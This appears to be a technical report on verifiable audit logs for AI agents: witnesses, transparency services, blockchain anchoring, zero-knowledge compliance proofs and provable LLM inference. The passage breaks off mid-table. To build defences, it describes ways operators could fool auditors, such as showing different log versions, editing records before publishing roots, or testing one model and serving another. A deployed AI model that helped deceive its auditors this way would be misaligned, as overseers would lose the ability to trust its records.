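Monitors usually find a split view after someone has already relied on it. Witnesses can prevent one by signing each root before anybody accepts it. The procedure is simple:

1. The witness keeps the last root it signed and the number of records under it.
2. The operator sends the witness a new root and a consistency proof from the old one.
3. The witness checks the proof and signs the new root.
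4. The auditor accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The witness sees only hashes, so a competitor or a university could do the job without learning what is in the records.

Suppose the auditor requires signatures from three of five witnesses. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both. An honest witness wouldn't do that, because no consistency proof connects the two histories. The operator therefore needs at least one corrupt witness to get both roots accepted. If the auditor requires four signatures, the operator needs three corrupt witnesses, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

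The auditor and the customer must also use the same list of witnesses. Otherwise the operator could show each of them a root signed by a different group. The witnesses check only that each version of the log extends the last, not that the records in it are true.

### Signed statements and receipts for AI records

In June 2026 the IETF published RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which extends the approach from certificates to signed statements about any product. It is a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage of an IETF standard. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues wrote it with software in mind, but designed it so that the log doesn't need to interpret the statements.

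An AI operator could publish its hourly root through a transparency service, which is a company or institution that runs a public log. The operator signs a statement containing the root and the number of records, and sends it to the service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published admission rules, then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof signed by the service, so anyone who has the service's public key can check it offline. Six certificate logs ended because they broke promises to add entries. A transparency service can't fail this way because it must add the statement before it releases the receipt.

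If a statement is too large or sensitive to share, the operator can register its hash instead. The service can still see when statements arrive and in what order. Birkholz and colleagues warn that this information could reveal when a company built and released its products.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a company can register false statements, or register some statements and withhold others. They advise rejecting any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted service. Browsers do this with certificates, and it works because a website can't use a certificate that lacks receipts. But an agent's email arrives whether or not anybody has registered a record of it. If an auditor rejects unregistered records three months later, that has no effect on emails whose records the operator never wanted to show.

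A closer equivalent of the browser would be a mail gateway that blocks an agent's email until it has a receipt for the approval. Every email would then have to wait for the transparency service, so this probably makes sense only for the riskiest actions.

### Proposals for agent logs

Several engineers have proposed ways to apply RFC 9943 to AI agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and none of the proposals below is a standard.

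The proposals differ on who should run the log. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs each record and an independent custodian keeps the log. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. It must also check that each new record follows from the previous one, so the operator couldn't later add a second record numbered 417 to the same chain. The draft covers actions with outside consequences, such as payments, contracts and access to regulated data. Its protection for hidden fields is weaker because it replaces a redacted value with its SHA-256 hash, and the definition doesn't include a salt.

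*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) instead has each agent platform run its own log, which only the platform may add to. Hood argues that agents then can't forge their own records, because they don't have the platform's signing key. This protects the platform from its agents, but it offers much less to an auditor who suspects the platform. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could run two parallel logs. He proposes that outside witnesses sign the roots, but leaves the witness protocol for a later version.

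The log in Hood's draft has to record only an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. These entries are public and could show that an agent existed and was active in January. They could not show what it sent, so the log would not settle the question about email 417 anyway.

The draft also contains a circular step. The log entry for a new agent must include the agent's identifier, which is the hash of its founding document. But the platform computes that hash only after it has added the log's receipt for the entry to the document. Hood also wrongly says that the EU's Article 12 requires cryptographically verifiable provenance.

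Another disagreement is about what a receipt proves. Emirdag writes that the architecture guarantees that no two people can be shown different versions of the same records. According to Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), someone who holds only a receipt knows that the service signed *a* log containing the record, but can't tell whether it showed everybody else the same log. To rule out a split view, somebody has to request consistency proofs and monitor the log, and Toraman leaves both outside the proposal. Toraman's account is the better one for an auditor to follow, because a dishonest service would ignore RFC 9943's requirement that transparency services keep a single history, and the auditor would find out only by comparing roots.

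Apple runs a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process some AI requests from its devices. The log lists the software those servers run, not what they do with each request. Software versions suit a public log because there are few of them and Apple wants outsiders to inspect them. Records of an AI system's actions are far more numerous, and most operators want to keep them private.

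### Anchoring roots in a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules, so that no single company can rewrite it. *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes the root of each batch of records on one. A small program on the blockchain, called a contract, stores the 32-byte root, a pointer to the previous root, the batch number, the time and the account that sent it. If the same account later submits a different root for the same batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

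The researchers estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper secondary network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The unprotected period in the table is the time needed to fill one batch at one event per second.

| Events per batch | Unprotected period | Roots anchored | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
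| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

The cost of publishing depends only on the number of roots. An operator that makes its batches ten times larger pays a tenth as much, but leaves its newest records open to rewriting for up to ten times as long.

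These costs are projections. The researchers measured how much computation 100 transactions used on a test network, then multiplied that by assumed fees and a price of $2,500 for one ether, Ethereum's currency. The 3,000-fold difference between the two cost columns comes entirely from the assumed fees, which fluctuate.

The paper also assumes one event per second, but an operator with a million records in a 90-day quarter averages one every 7.8 seconds, so a batch of 100 takes about 13 minutes to fill, and much longer overnight. Anchoring at fixed times would be safer. At the paper's assumed fees, an operator that anchored one root an hour would pay about $5 a quarter on the secondary network and about $14,900 on Ethereum. Hourly qualified timestamps from SK ID Solutions would cost about €108 a quarter, but European courts would presume that their dates are correct.

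*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* suggests anchoring high-impact events, including approvals and data transfers, immediately and routine messages in periodic batches. This shortens the unprotected period for the events that matter most. But anyone watching the blockchain can also see when those events happen, which anchoring at fixed times would hide.

The secondary network adds a risk because many such networks rely on one computer, the sequencer, to order transactions. If the sequencer fails or rejects a transaction, the operator may be able to submit the root directly through Ethereum, at greater expense. The newest records remain unprotected until their root is anchored, but roots already anchored are unaffected.

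### Choosing where to anchor

The simplest alternative to all of these is a signed digest, a root hash that the operator signs and sends directly to the auditor. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for cloud customers, uses signed digest files, which are useful as long as Amazon is not a party to the dispute. The table adapts a comparison in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

| Method | Whom the auditor must trust | Who can verify | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
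|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key, and whoever stored the digest | Anyone with the digest and the signer's public key | Which key belongs to the signer |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock, honesty and key security | Anyone who accepts the authority's certificate | Which authority to use |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or the monitors and witnesses who check it | Anyone with a receipt and the log's public key | Which log to use |
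| Blockchain | The network to stay available and keep its history | Anyone with the record and its proof | Which contract and account belong to the operator |

Recipients of a signed digest can detect a split view only if they compare their copies. A timestamp authority doesn't help them detect one, because it will date any hash it receives. Publishing the root hash in a transparency log or on a blockchain does expose a split view, provided everyone checks the same log or chain.

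The paper's own version of the table lists "none" for what the parties must agree on before using a blockchain. This is true of the blockchain itself, since nobody has to choose a company to trust, but the paper explains elsewhere that the verifier must learn which contract and account belong to the operator, for example from a signed notice. An operator with two accounts could anchor a separate log from each, then give one address to the auditor and the other to the customer. Both sets of roots would be on the same public blockchain, but neither the auditor nor the customer would know to look for the other log. The operator therefore has to publish its address where everyone will see it, such as in its customer agreements.

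A blockchain is most useful when the parties have no intermediary in common. Suppose a German company's agent delegates a task to a Brazilian company's agent, money goes missing, and each company rejects the other's log. If both had been publishing their logs' root hashes on a public blockchain, an arbitrator could check either log without relying on a service that one side had chosen. The hashes would also remain available even if one of the companies had since closed.

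In most audits, the AI company signs a contract with its auditor, and the contract can name a transparency log or a timestamp authority. The researchers concede that either may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, and that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. They did not test the alternatives, so their experiment does not show that a blockchain works better. For the six American companies now choosing auditors, a transparency log with a few independent witnesses looks like the better option, perhaps with a qualified timestamp on each root for use in European courts.

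### Watching for late roots and keeping the contents

Publishing a root achieves little if nobody checks it. An operator that finds a damaging record in the current batch can delay publishing the next root while it edits the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists this as a limitation and notes that someone outside has to monitor whether roots are published regularly.

Publishing roots on a fixed schedule makes delays obvious. The operator could promise to publish a root within five minutes of every hour, even when there are no new records, and the contract could treat a missing root as a record-keeping failure. An auditor hired in April could find January's gaps from the dates of the published roots, but someone who notices a gap the same day can ask for an explanation while the staff still remember what happened and the server logs still exist.

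Somebody also has to pay for monitoring the log. Google monitors certificate logs because unsafe websites harm Chrome's users, but it has no similar reason to monitor an AI company's action log. Customers, insurers or a regulator might have one. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests that operators deposit money, which anyone who proves misconduct can claim. This could work for conflicting roots, since the signatures on the two roots prove the misconduct. It is less suitable for late roots, which often have innocent causes.

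The log's contents also have to be preserved, because a root proves that a log existed but nobody can recover a record from it. Certificate logs regularly face this problem when they close. Let's Encrypt (2025) scheduled the complete shutdown of its older logs for February 2026. When another log went offline in January 2026, Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, offered its archive as a torrent, which volunteers can keep sharing without a central server.

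An AI operator can't hand out its records like that, but it can deposit encrypted copies with an outside custodian and keep the keys. The copies will survive if the operator loses a server or uses a storage migration as an excuse to lose records. The operator could still withhold the keys, so the contract also needs to specify a penalty for that.

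## Proving a property of hidden records in zero knowledge

Once the operator has published a root for the quarter, the auditor can check any record that the operator opens. But to confirm this way that a person approved every external email, the auditor would have to read them all, including customers' names and contract terms. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that the rule holds for every record under the root without opening any.

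### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

The operator acts as the prover and the auditor as the verifier. Both know a public statement, *x*, but only the operator knows the private data, *w*, that make it true. They agree in advance on a relation *R*, a precise test that *x* and *w* together either pass or fail. The proof convinces the auditor that the operator knows a *w* that passes, without revealing *w*.

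Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the three properties that such a proof needs:

- completeness: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of any true statement
- soundness: no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement
- zero knowledge: the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true

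A vendor that advertises a "complete" proof system is promising only that an honest operator can always produce a proof, not that the log contains every event.

Soundness alone is too weak for an audit. A root has only 256 bits, and there are vastly more possible logs of a million records than possible roots, so some other log with an approval for every email almost certainly has the same root as the real one. The statement "some compliant log has this root" is therefore almost certainly true even if the real log isn't compliant, and proving it wouldn't help the auditor. The auditor needs *knowledge soundness*, which means that the operator must know a compliant log with that root. Since nobody can feasibly find two logs with the same root, the log the operator knows must be the one it committed to.

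### Every external email in the log

Here is how the operator could divide the information for the email claim:

| Public | Private |
|---|---|
| The log's root and the number of records, one million | The records and their salts |
| The rule, including a list of the firm's own email domains | The grants, which are the signed approvals |
| The authorization server's public key | |

The operator writes the rule as a circuit, which is a fixed list of additions and multiplications. The circuit:

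1. hashes every record with its salt, rebuilds the whole tree and requires the result to equal the public root
2. compares each recipient's domain with the firm's own, and sets *e* to 1 for an external email and 0 for anything else
3. checks the server's signature on the grant, compares the grant's recipient and attachment hash with the email's, and sets *a* to 1 if everything matches and 0 if not
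4. requires *e* × (1 − *a*) = 0 for every record

An approved external email gives 1 × 0 = 0, and an internal email gives 0 whether or not it was approved. Record 417 is external and has no grant, so it gives 1 × 1 = 1. The circuit fails, so the operator can't produce a proof.

The auditor checks all this without seeing the values. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) explains that the prover encodes every step of the calculation as a polynomial and commits to it, and the auditor then checks the polynomial at a few points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. With more than 10⁷⁶ possible points, a false polynomial will almost certainly fail at a random one, even if the calculation has billions of steps. The prover adds random masking so that the checked points reveal nothing about the records. The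 prover can derive the points from a hash of its own messages, so the auditor doesn't need to be online, and anyone can check the proof later.

The circuit has to rebuild the whole tree so that leaving out or changing any record gives a different root. If it only checked that each external email the operator supplied had an inclusion proof and a grant, the operator could leave out record 417 and every check would still pass. Rebuilding also takes less computation, since it needs about 2 million hashes, while a million separate inclusion proofs would need about 21 million. If the operator splits the log into batches and proves the rule for each, the auditor must check that the proofs cover every batch.

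With Crosby and Wallach's flags, the circuit could skip any branch with no external emails, but the auditor would have to trust the harness to set the flags correctly. Step 2 avoids the need for that trust by using the recipient's address to determine whether an email is external.

After a successful check, the auditor knows that the operator has one million records that produce this root, and that each record the circuit counts as an external email has a matching grant signed with the server's key. The auditor doesn't know how many external emails there were, and if there were none, the rule holds trivially. The auditor should therefore ask for the number of external emails as a public output and compare it with the mail provider's count.

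If the log contains even one violation, the auditor learns only that no proof arrived. An operator whose log contains three unapproved emails could give a more useful answer by proving that there were exactly three.

The operator could also prove approval for each email before sending it. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, a 2026 proposal, the public statement includes a commitment to the requested action, a policy identifier and data showing that the request is fresh. The agent's secret and the details of its permission stay private. The proposal distinguishes proof of permission from evidence of what the agent did. An agent could prove that it is allowed to send one email and then send a different one, unless the gateway checks that the two match.

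### Secret court orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind for American courts. Judges can order technology companies to hand over users' data, and they often seal the orders and forbid the companies from telling the users. In 2016, Google received 27,850 data requests from US law enforcement agencies. That year, a Brooklyn prosecutor faced accusations of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest.

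Under the design:

1. The judge posts a commitment to each order on a public ledger, with the date when the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its data request, with a proof that the request matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.

Frankle and colleagues implemented three kinds of proof. A party can show that it knows the contents of a commitment, that two commitments have the same contents, or that a commitment has the same contents as one of up to 1,000 others. The last kind hides which judge approved a request, and when.

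For an AI agent, the authorization server would play the judge's role, the agent's team would play the agency's, and the mail gateway would play the company's. A proof that two commitments have the same contents would also let the auditor match an attachment across logs that use different salts. The operator needs all the salts to make the proof. In the court system, the judge includes hers in the secret order.

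Matching each request against a group of commitments hides whether two requests rely on the same approval. If a firm's policy requires a separate approval for each email, its circuit must also prevent an agent from using one approval twice.

Each proof took a few seconds to a couple of minutes to make, which Frankle and colleagues considered acceptable because the paperwork for a surveillance request often takes hours or days. An agent is much busier, and at three seconds each, proofs for 100,000 emails would take about three and a half days on one computer like theirs. Frankle and colleagues used SHA-256 because it is common, but they note that other hash functions may suit circuits better. An operator that expects to need these proofs should choose its hash function with this in mind before it starts the log.

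Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make the ledger match real events, so they rely partly on the parties watching each other. If an agency commits to one request and sends the company another, the company can tell the judge. If the agency and the company collude, the only remaining check is a judge who asks for the ledger entries when the evidence reaches court. The same weakness arises when one firm runs the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway. MIT News reported in 2018 that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges.

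### Proofs about training data

An AI developer may want to prove something about its training data, such as that they contain no images belonging to a particular photographer. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built an early system for this called ZkAudit. It works in three steps:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the training examples.
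2. It trains the model, then publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a proof that training on the committed examples produced them.
3. A user sends an audit function *F*. The developer publishes the output of *F*, with a proof that it ran *F* on the same examples and weights.

Without the second step, the developer could commit to a clean dataset and release a model trained on another.

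The researchers tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with up to about 3.5 million parameters, and on a film recommender with about a million. Their copyright audit cost $108 for 1,020 pictures of flowers, or about 10 cents each. It extracted numerical features from each picture and proved that these features were unlike those of the copyright holder's work. The result therefore depends on how well the features capture similarity.

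To check whether the recommender was suppressing a film, one audit estimated the film's rank. This cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points, using 600 samples, and $10.59 for one within 1 point, using 14,979. The most expensive audit cost $8,456, because it required training the recommender twice to measure the effect of changing its inputs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. That comparison makes the proofs look better than it should, because they replace only the calculations, while financial auditors also investigate where the numbers came from.

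A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the output of *F*, but that output can reveal a lot. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that *F* could print the training data, in which case the developer may refuse to answer. Narrow questions can also expose records gradually. An auditor who could ask how many emails went to any address on any day could eventually reconstruct much of a log. The parties should therefore agree on the list of questions, or at least limit their number.

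Later designs put more information into the commitments. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each leaf of the Merkle tree covers a training example together with its source and licence. The developer can then prove that it stayed within a quota, for example that no more than a tenth of the examples in each pass over the data came from one website. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model to an approved dataset without proving every step of training, which would take most of the computation. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) reports that a full proof has an overhead of about 4,000 times for a simple statistical model trained on 4 GB of data.

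### Whether a bank's records were used

A bank that suspects a competitor of training a model on stolen customer records might have to disclose those records to prove the theft. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, proposes a protocol for a bank, a trainer and an auditor.

Before training starts, the bank publishes a commitment to its records, and the trainer publishes one to its training data. Afterwards, the trainer proves that it trained the model correctly on the committed data. The protocol also checks each training example against the bank's committed set, without showing the auditor the contents of either. Each check takes 4.5 milliseconds and adds 20 KB, however large the dataset is. For 30,000 examples, the checks take a little over two minutes and add about 600 MB.

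The thesis covers only linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks. Its training proof and membership check also use different kinds of commitment, and nothing yet ensures that both cover the same data. A dishonest trainer might therefore use the stolen records in one and harmless records in the other. Sharma calls fixing this the highest priority for future work.

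The same gap could appear in an agent's log. Suppose an operator builds one hash tree with SHA-256 for ordinary audits and another with a hash function that takes less computation in zero-knowledge circuits. A proof about the second tree doesn't establish anything about the first unless the operator also proves that both contain the same records.

### An audit workflow for a credit model

Scaramuzza and colleagues build an audit process called ZKMLOps around existing proof software. In their example, a bank must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model and approved input data. The model is confidential. The bank publishes a hash of the compiled model and the Merkle root of the approved inputs, and both are public inputs to every proof. If the bank changes the model, even by recalibrating it, the hash changes and the old proofs don't apply to the new version.

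They write that this process still requires trust, but in the cryptography and the link between the proof and the committed files rather than in the bank's honesty. The proofs cover only the committed model, so the bank could still run a different one for its customers. Detecting that requires separate evidence about the running service.

The table shows what these systems measured. The researchers used different computers and proved different things, so it isn't a ranking.

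| System | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | A match between one commitment and another, or one of up to 1,000 | Seconds to a couple of minutes | A few milliseconds to 0.34 seconds | 287 bytes |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image, full-size MobileNet v2 | 48 to 328 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 9 KB |
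| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One output from a model with 110 to 7,800 parameters | 0.4 to 0.7 seconds | 0.15 to 0.33 seconds | 21 to 33 KB |
| Sharma | One training step on up to 256 records with 23 fields | About 3 seconds | About 0.5 seconds | About 80 KB |

Verification takes little computation in every case, so the operator does most of the computing. For the small models in ZKMLOps, proving an output took roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as computing it. ZKMLOps also reports tests of five versions of MobileNet v2, with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters. Each took about 7.8 seconds, which the paper attributes to the software padding all five circuits to the same size. Each version was run only once, so the tests are weak evidence about how the time grows with model size.

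*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) points out that Aegis, an earlier system for proving that agents follow a policy, drew its published proof times from a probability distribution in a simulation instead of measuring them.

### Commit first, then choose the test

A proof that a model is accurate applies only to the data used to test it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a dishonest developer who already knew the audit data could certify a model as over 99% accurate on it, though the model scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. They reviewed nine published systems for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in those systems works as designed, but it proves a narrower claim than the one an auditor wants to check.

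Their remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data, which they do by fixing the order of the steps:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of test cases and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer proves how the committed model performs on that sample.

The developer can't fit the model to the test, because it committed to the model before the auditor chose the cases. Once the developer has seen the sample, the auditor can't reuse it for the next audit, because the developer could fit the next model to those cases, as it could with a public benchmark.

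Luck and colleagues calculate how large the sample must be. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t*, and passes any model whose error rate on *n* test cases is no more than *t* + *δ*. The chance of failing a model that meets the target, or of passing one whose true error rate is above *t* + 2*δ*, is at most 2e^(−2*nδ*²). With 10,000 cases and *δ* = 0.02, this bound is about 0.0007. With a 5% target, the auditor would pass a model with up to 7% errors on the sample, and could be confident that its true error rate was no more than 9%.

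Halving the margin to 0.01 takes 40,000 cases. ZKMLOps reports 7.8 seconds per case for MobileNet models. At that rate, separate proofs would take about 22 hours for 10,000 cases and three and a half days for 40,000. Finding enough correctly labelled cases that the developer has never seen may be harder for the auditor than paying for the computing.

The auditor doesn't need a sample to check the email claim, because the circuit checks every record. The operator can also safely know the rule in advance, since it is supposed to follow that rule. But the operator must publish the root before it learns which records the auditor will open or what else the auditor will ask. Otherwise it could write the log to fit the auditor's requests.

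### What the auditor still has to inspect

The rule encoded in a circuit may differ from the rule in its description. If the email circuit checks only the "To" field, it will miss an outsider who was copied in. Adding a contractor's domain to the list of the firm's own domains would also make the circuit treat every email to that contractor as internal.

Other mistakes are harder to see. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe the standard way for a circuit to divide *a* by *c* and round down, which is to require that *a* = *b* × *c* + *r*, where the remainder *r* is at least 0 and less than *c*. For 7 ÷ 2, this gives *b* = 3 and *r* = 1. If a programmer forgot the limit on *r*, a dishonest prover could claim that *b* = 0 and *r* = 7, and the equation would still hold. Sharma found and fixed a flaw of this kind in a real system's check for linear regression, where a missing condition allowed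 false proofs.

Rounding can also change an answer, because circuits work with whole numbers and models usually don't. Scaramuzza and colleagues report a relative error of up to 0.1%. If a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5, an error of that size could make it refuse an applicant who scored 0.5003.

The auditor needs the circuit's source code and must check that the key it uses to verify proofs belongs to that circuit. Publishing the code for a log rule reveals nothing about the records, but ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, which some developers would rather keep secret. In 2025, Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs, so an auditor will probably need a specialist to read the code.

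Many proof systems need public parameters that someone generates from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can prove false statements, so an operator that generates the parameters alone can forge any proof. The usual protection is to have many parties contribute randomness, which keeps the parameters safe if at least one party destroys its share. ZkAudit's parameters work for any audit function, and more than 75 parties contributed to them. Frankle and colleagues built a system that needs new parameters for each circuit, and they suggest that institutions such as the Supreme Court generate them together. An AI auditor could contribute a share itself, and would then need to trust only itself.

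Some systems avoid secret parameters but produce larger proofs. The choice of system also affects how long a proof remains convincing, because a large quantum computer could break the two systems that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested. Systems built only on hash functions should be safer. A trusted timestamp could help by showing that a proof existed before anyone had a machine capable of forging it.

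*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* states that its design relies on a "committed-value assumption", meaning that the proof starts from whatever value somebody committed to. Cryptography can sometimes also prove the value's immediate source. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe tools that prove a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report was accurate. For training data, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record so that the developer couldn't invent or duplicate people, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

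In the email circuit, the server's signature stops the harness from forging an approval, provided that the people who run the harness can't use the server's key. The proof doesn't show who can use that key, so the auditor has to find out separately.

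## Proving what a model computed

All entries in an evaluation file, and many in an agent's log, contain text that the operator attributes to a particular language model. A commitment from January shows that nobody has changed this text since, but not which model wrote it. An operator could run its safety tests on a cautious model and sell access to a cheaper one. An employee could also have typed the text.

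Outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Customers have the same problem, because a reply from a cheaper model may still read well. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a remedy in which the company commits to a model's weights, then proves for each reply that the committed model produced it.

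If the proofs for an evaluation file and an agent's log use the same commitment, the auditor knows that the tested model also produced the logged text. For record 417, these proofs could show that the text of the email to j.ortiz@example.org came from the model the firm had tested. They couldn't show that anybody approved the email or that the agent sent it.

### The prompt, the random seed and the ending

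Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *W* is the committed weights, *x* the prompt, *r* a random seed, *y* the reply, and *F* the exact procedure for running the model. An operator that controls the prompt, the seed or the ending of the reply can give a valid proof of a misleading result.

An operator could add a hidden instruction to every test question, telling the model to refuse anything risky, and leave it out for customers. The model would look safer in the test than it is in use. Sable's verifier therefore needs the complete prompt, including any instructions placed before the question. An operator that wanted to keep the prompt secret would also have to prove that the prompt matches a commitment in the log.

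The seed matters because language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, favouring the more likely ones. If a model passes a test on 30% of tries, an operator that tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass to put in the file. Sable computes the seed by hashing a number from the client together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings, so each question has only one possible answer. The operator could still refuse to answer until it gets a number it likes, so the auditor should count the refusals.

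A shortened reply can mislead too. A reply cut off after "I can't help with that" looks like a refusal, even if the model went on to help. Sable proves that the reply ended either where the model stopped on its own or at the agreed length limit.

### Why the proofs use whole numbers

Computers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only the leading digits of each number. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1.

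Graphics processors (GPUs) may add numbers in a different order depending on the software and on how many requests they handle at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and every later token is then based on different text.

A proof needs a single correct answer, so Sable and most similar systems replace the model with an integer version in which every rounding step follows a fixed rule. Attestable, a start-up working on such proofs, also uses integers for its matrix multiplications and calls this a temporary limitation, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

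Integers cause a different problem. The arithmetic inside a proof starts again from zero when it reaches a large prime number *p*, just as 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. If a value in the model could grow past *p*, a dishonest operator could pass off a false sum as a true one. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and keeps every value below it. For example, a sum in one of its ordinary layers has at most 2¹⁵ terms of at most 127² each, so it can reach only about a quarter of *p*.

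The integer version also behaves a little differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, had the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of encyclopedia text. If the disagreements were independent, a 20-token reply would match throughout only about 5% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a model predicts its own replies better than it predicts encyclopedia text. Even so, an operator that served the 16-bit version would often be unable to prove an honest reply.

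Sable solves this by having the operator serve the integer version to customers. On one GPU handling 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version. With one request at a time, it was slightly faster.

An operator could instead test the integer version and serve the 16-bit one, but the results might not carry over. Solberg tested both versions of another model, Qwen3-32B, on 1,319 maths problems. The integer version scored only 1.7 percentage points lower, but it began 527 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. An established 8-bit method also changed the style, in 324 answers, so the effect isn't limited to proofs. An auditor who cares about how often a model refuses or warns people should want a test of the exact version that customers use.

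### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Fortunately, checking a matrix multiplication takes much less work than doing it. Take this small example:

```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

The auditor picks two random numbers, say 10 and 3, and adds 10 times the top row to 3 times the bottom row. In the left-hand matrix this gives (19, 32), and in the answer it gives (319, 370). Multiplying (19, 32) by the middle matrix also gives (319, 370), so the answer passes. If the operator had changed the 50 to 51, the answer would have given (319, 373) and failed.

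For matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, full multiplication takes about 134 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 79 million. The operator must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew they would be 10 and 3, it could add 3 to a number in the top row and subtract 10 from the one below, and the errors would cancel.

Sable uses a method called sumcheck. Over several rounds, it reduces the claim about a whole matrix multiplication to claims about a few values computed from the committed matrices, so the auditor doesn't need the matrices. For steps that aren't simple sums and products, such as exponentials, the operator proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

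### From 15 minutes to six cents

The first proofs for large language models were slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In January 2025, *TopLoc* estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days. That is about 17 minutes per token, and the estimate seems to assume a separate proof for each token. But once the reply is complete, the operator can run the model over all of it in a single pass and prove only that pass.

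Sable can prove what Qwen2.5-32B computed on 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer version of the model on the same tokens. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though it also runs on a newer GPU.

At these rates, proving a random sample of 1,000 replies of this length would take about a day on one GPU and cost $64. The operator could generate the proofs after the auditor chooses the sample, as long as it has kept the exact prompts, replies, seeds and weights.

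Sable's proofs gradually reveal the model, however, because they are not zero-knowledge. The system encodes the weights so that any half of the encoded data can be used to reconstruct them all, and each proof reveals a few randomly chosen pieces. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could recover every weight. Luck and colleagues' example of an accuracy audit used 10,000 test cases, so two such audits would give the auditor the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

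### What FlashProve checks

Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, hides the weights. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that it sends each token through only part of the network, about 16 billion parameters.

By default, FlashProve takes a window of 1,024 tokens and proves only which single token has the highest probability of coming next under the model. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than being the model's top choice. Solberg, who compares the two systems in detail, adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and would accept a shortened reply as valid.

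| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
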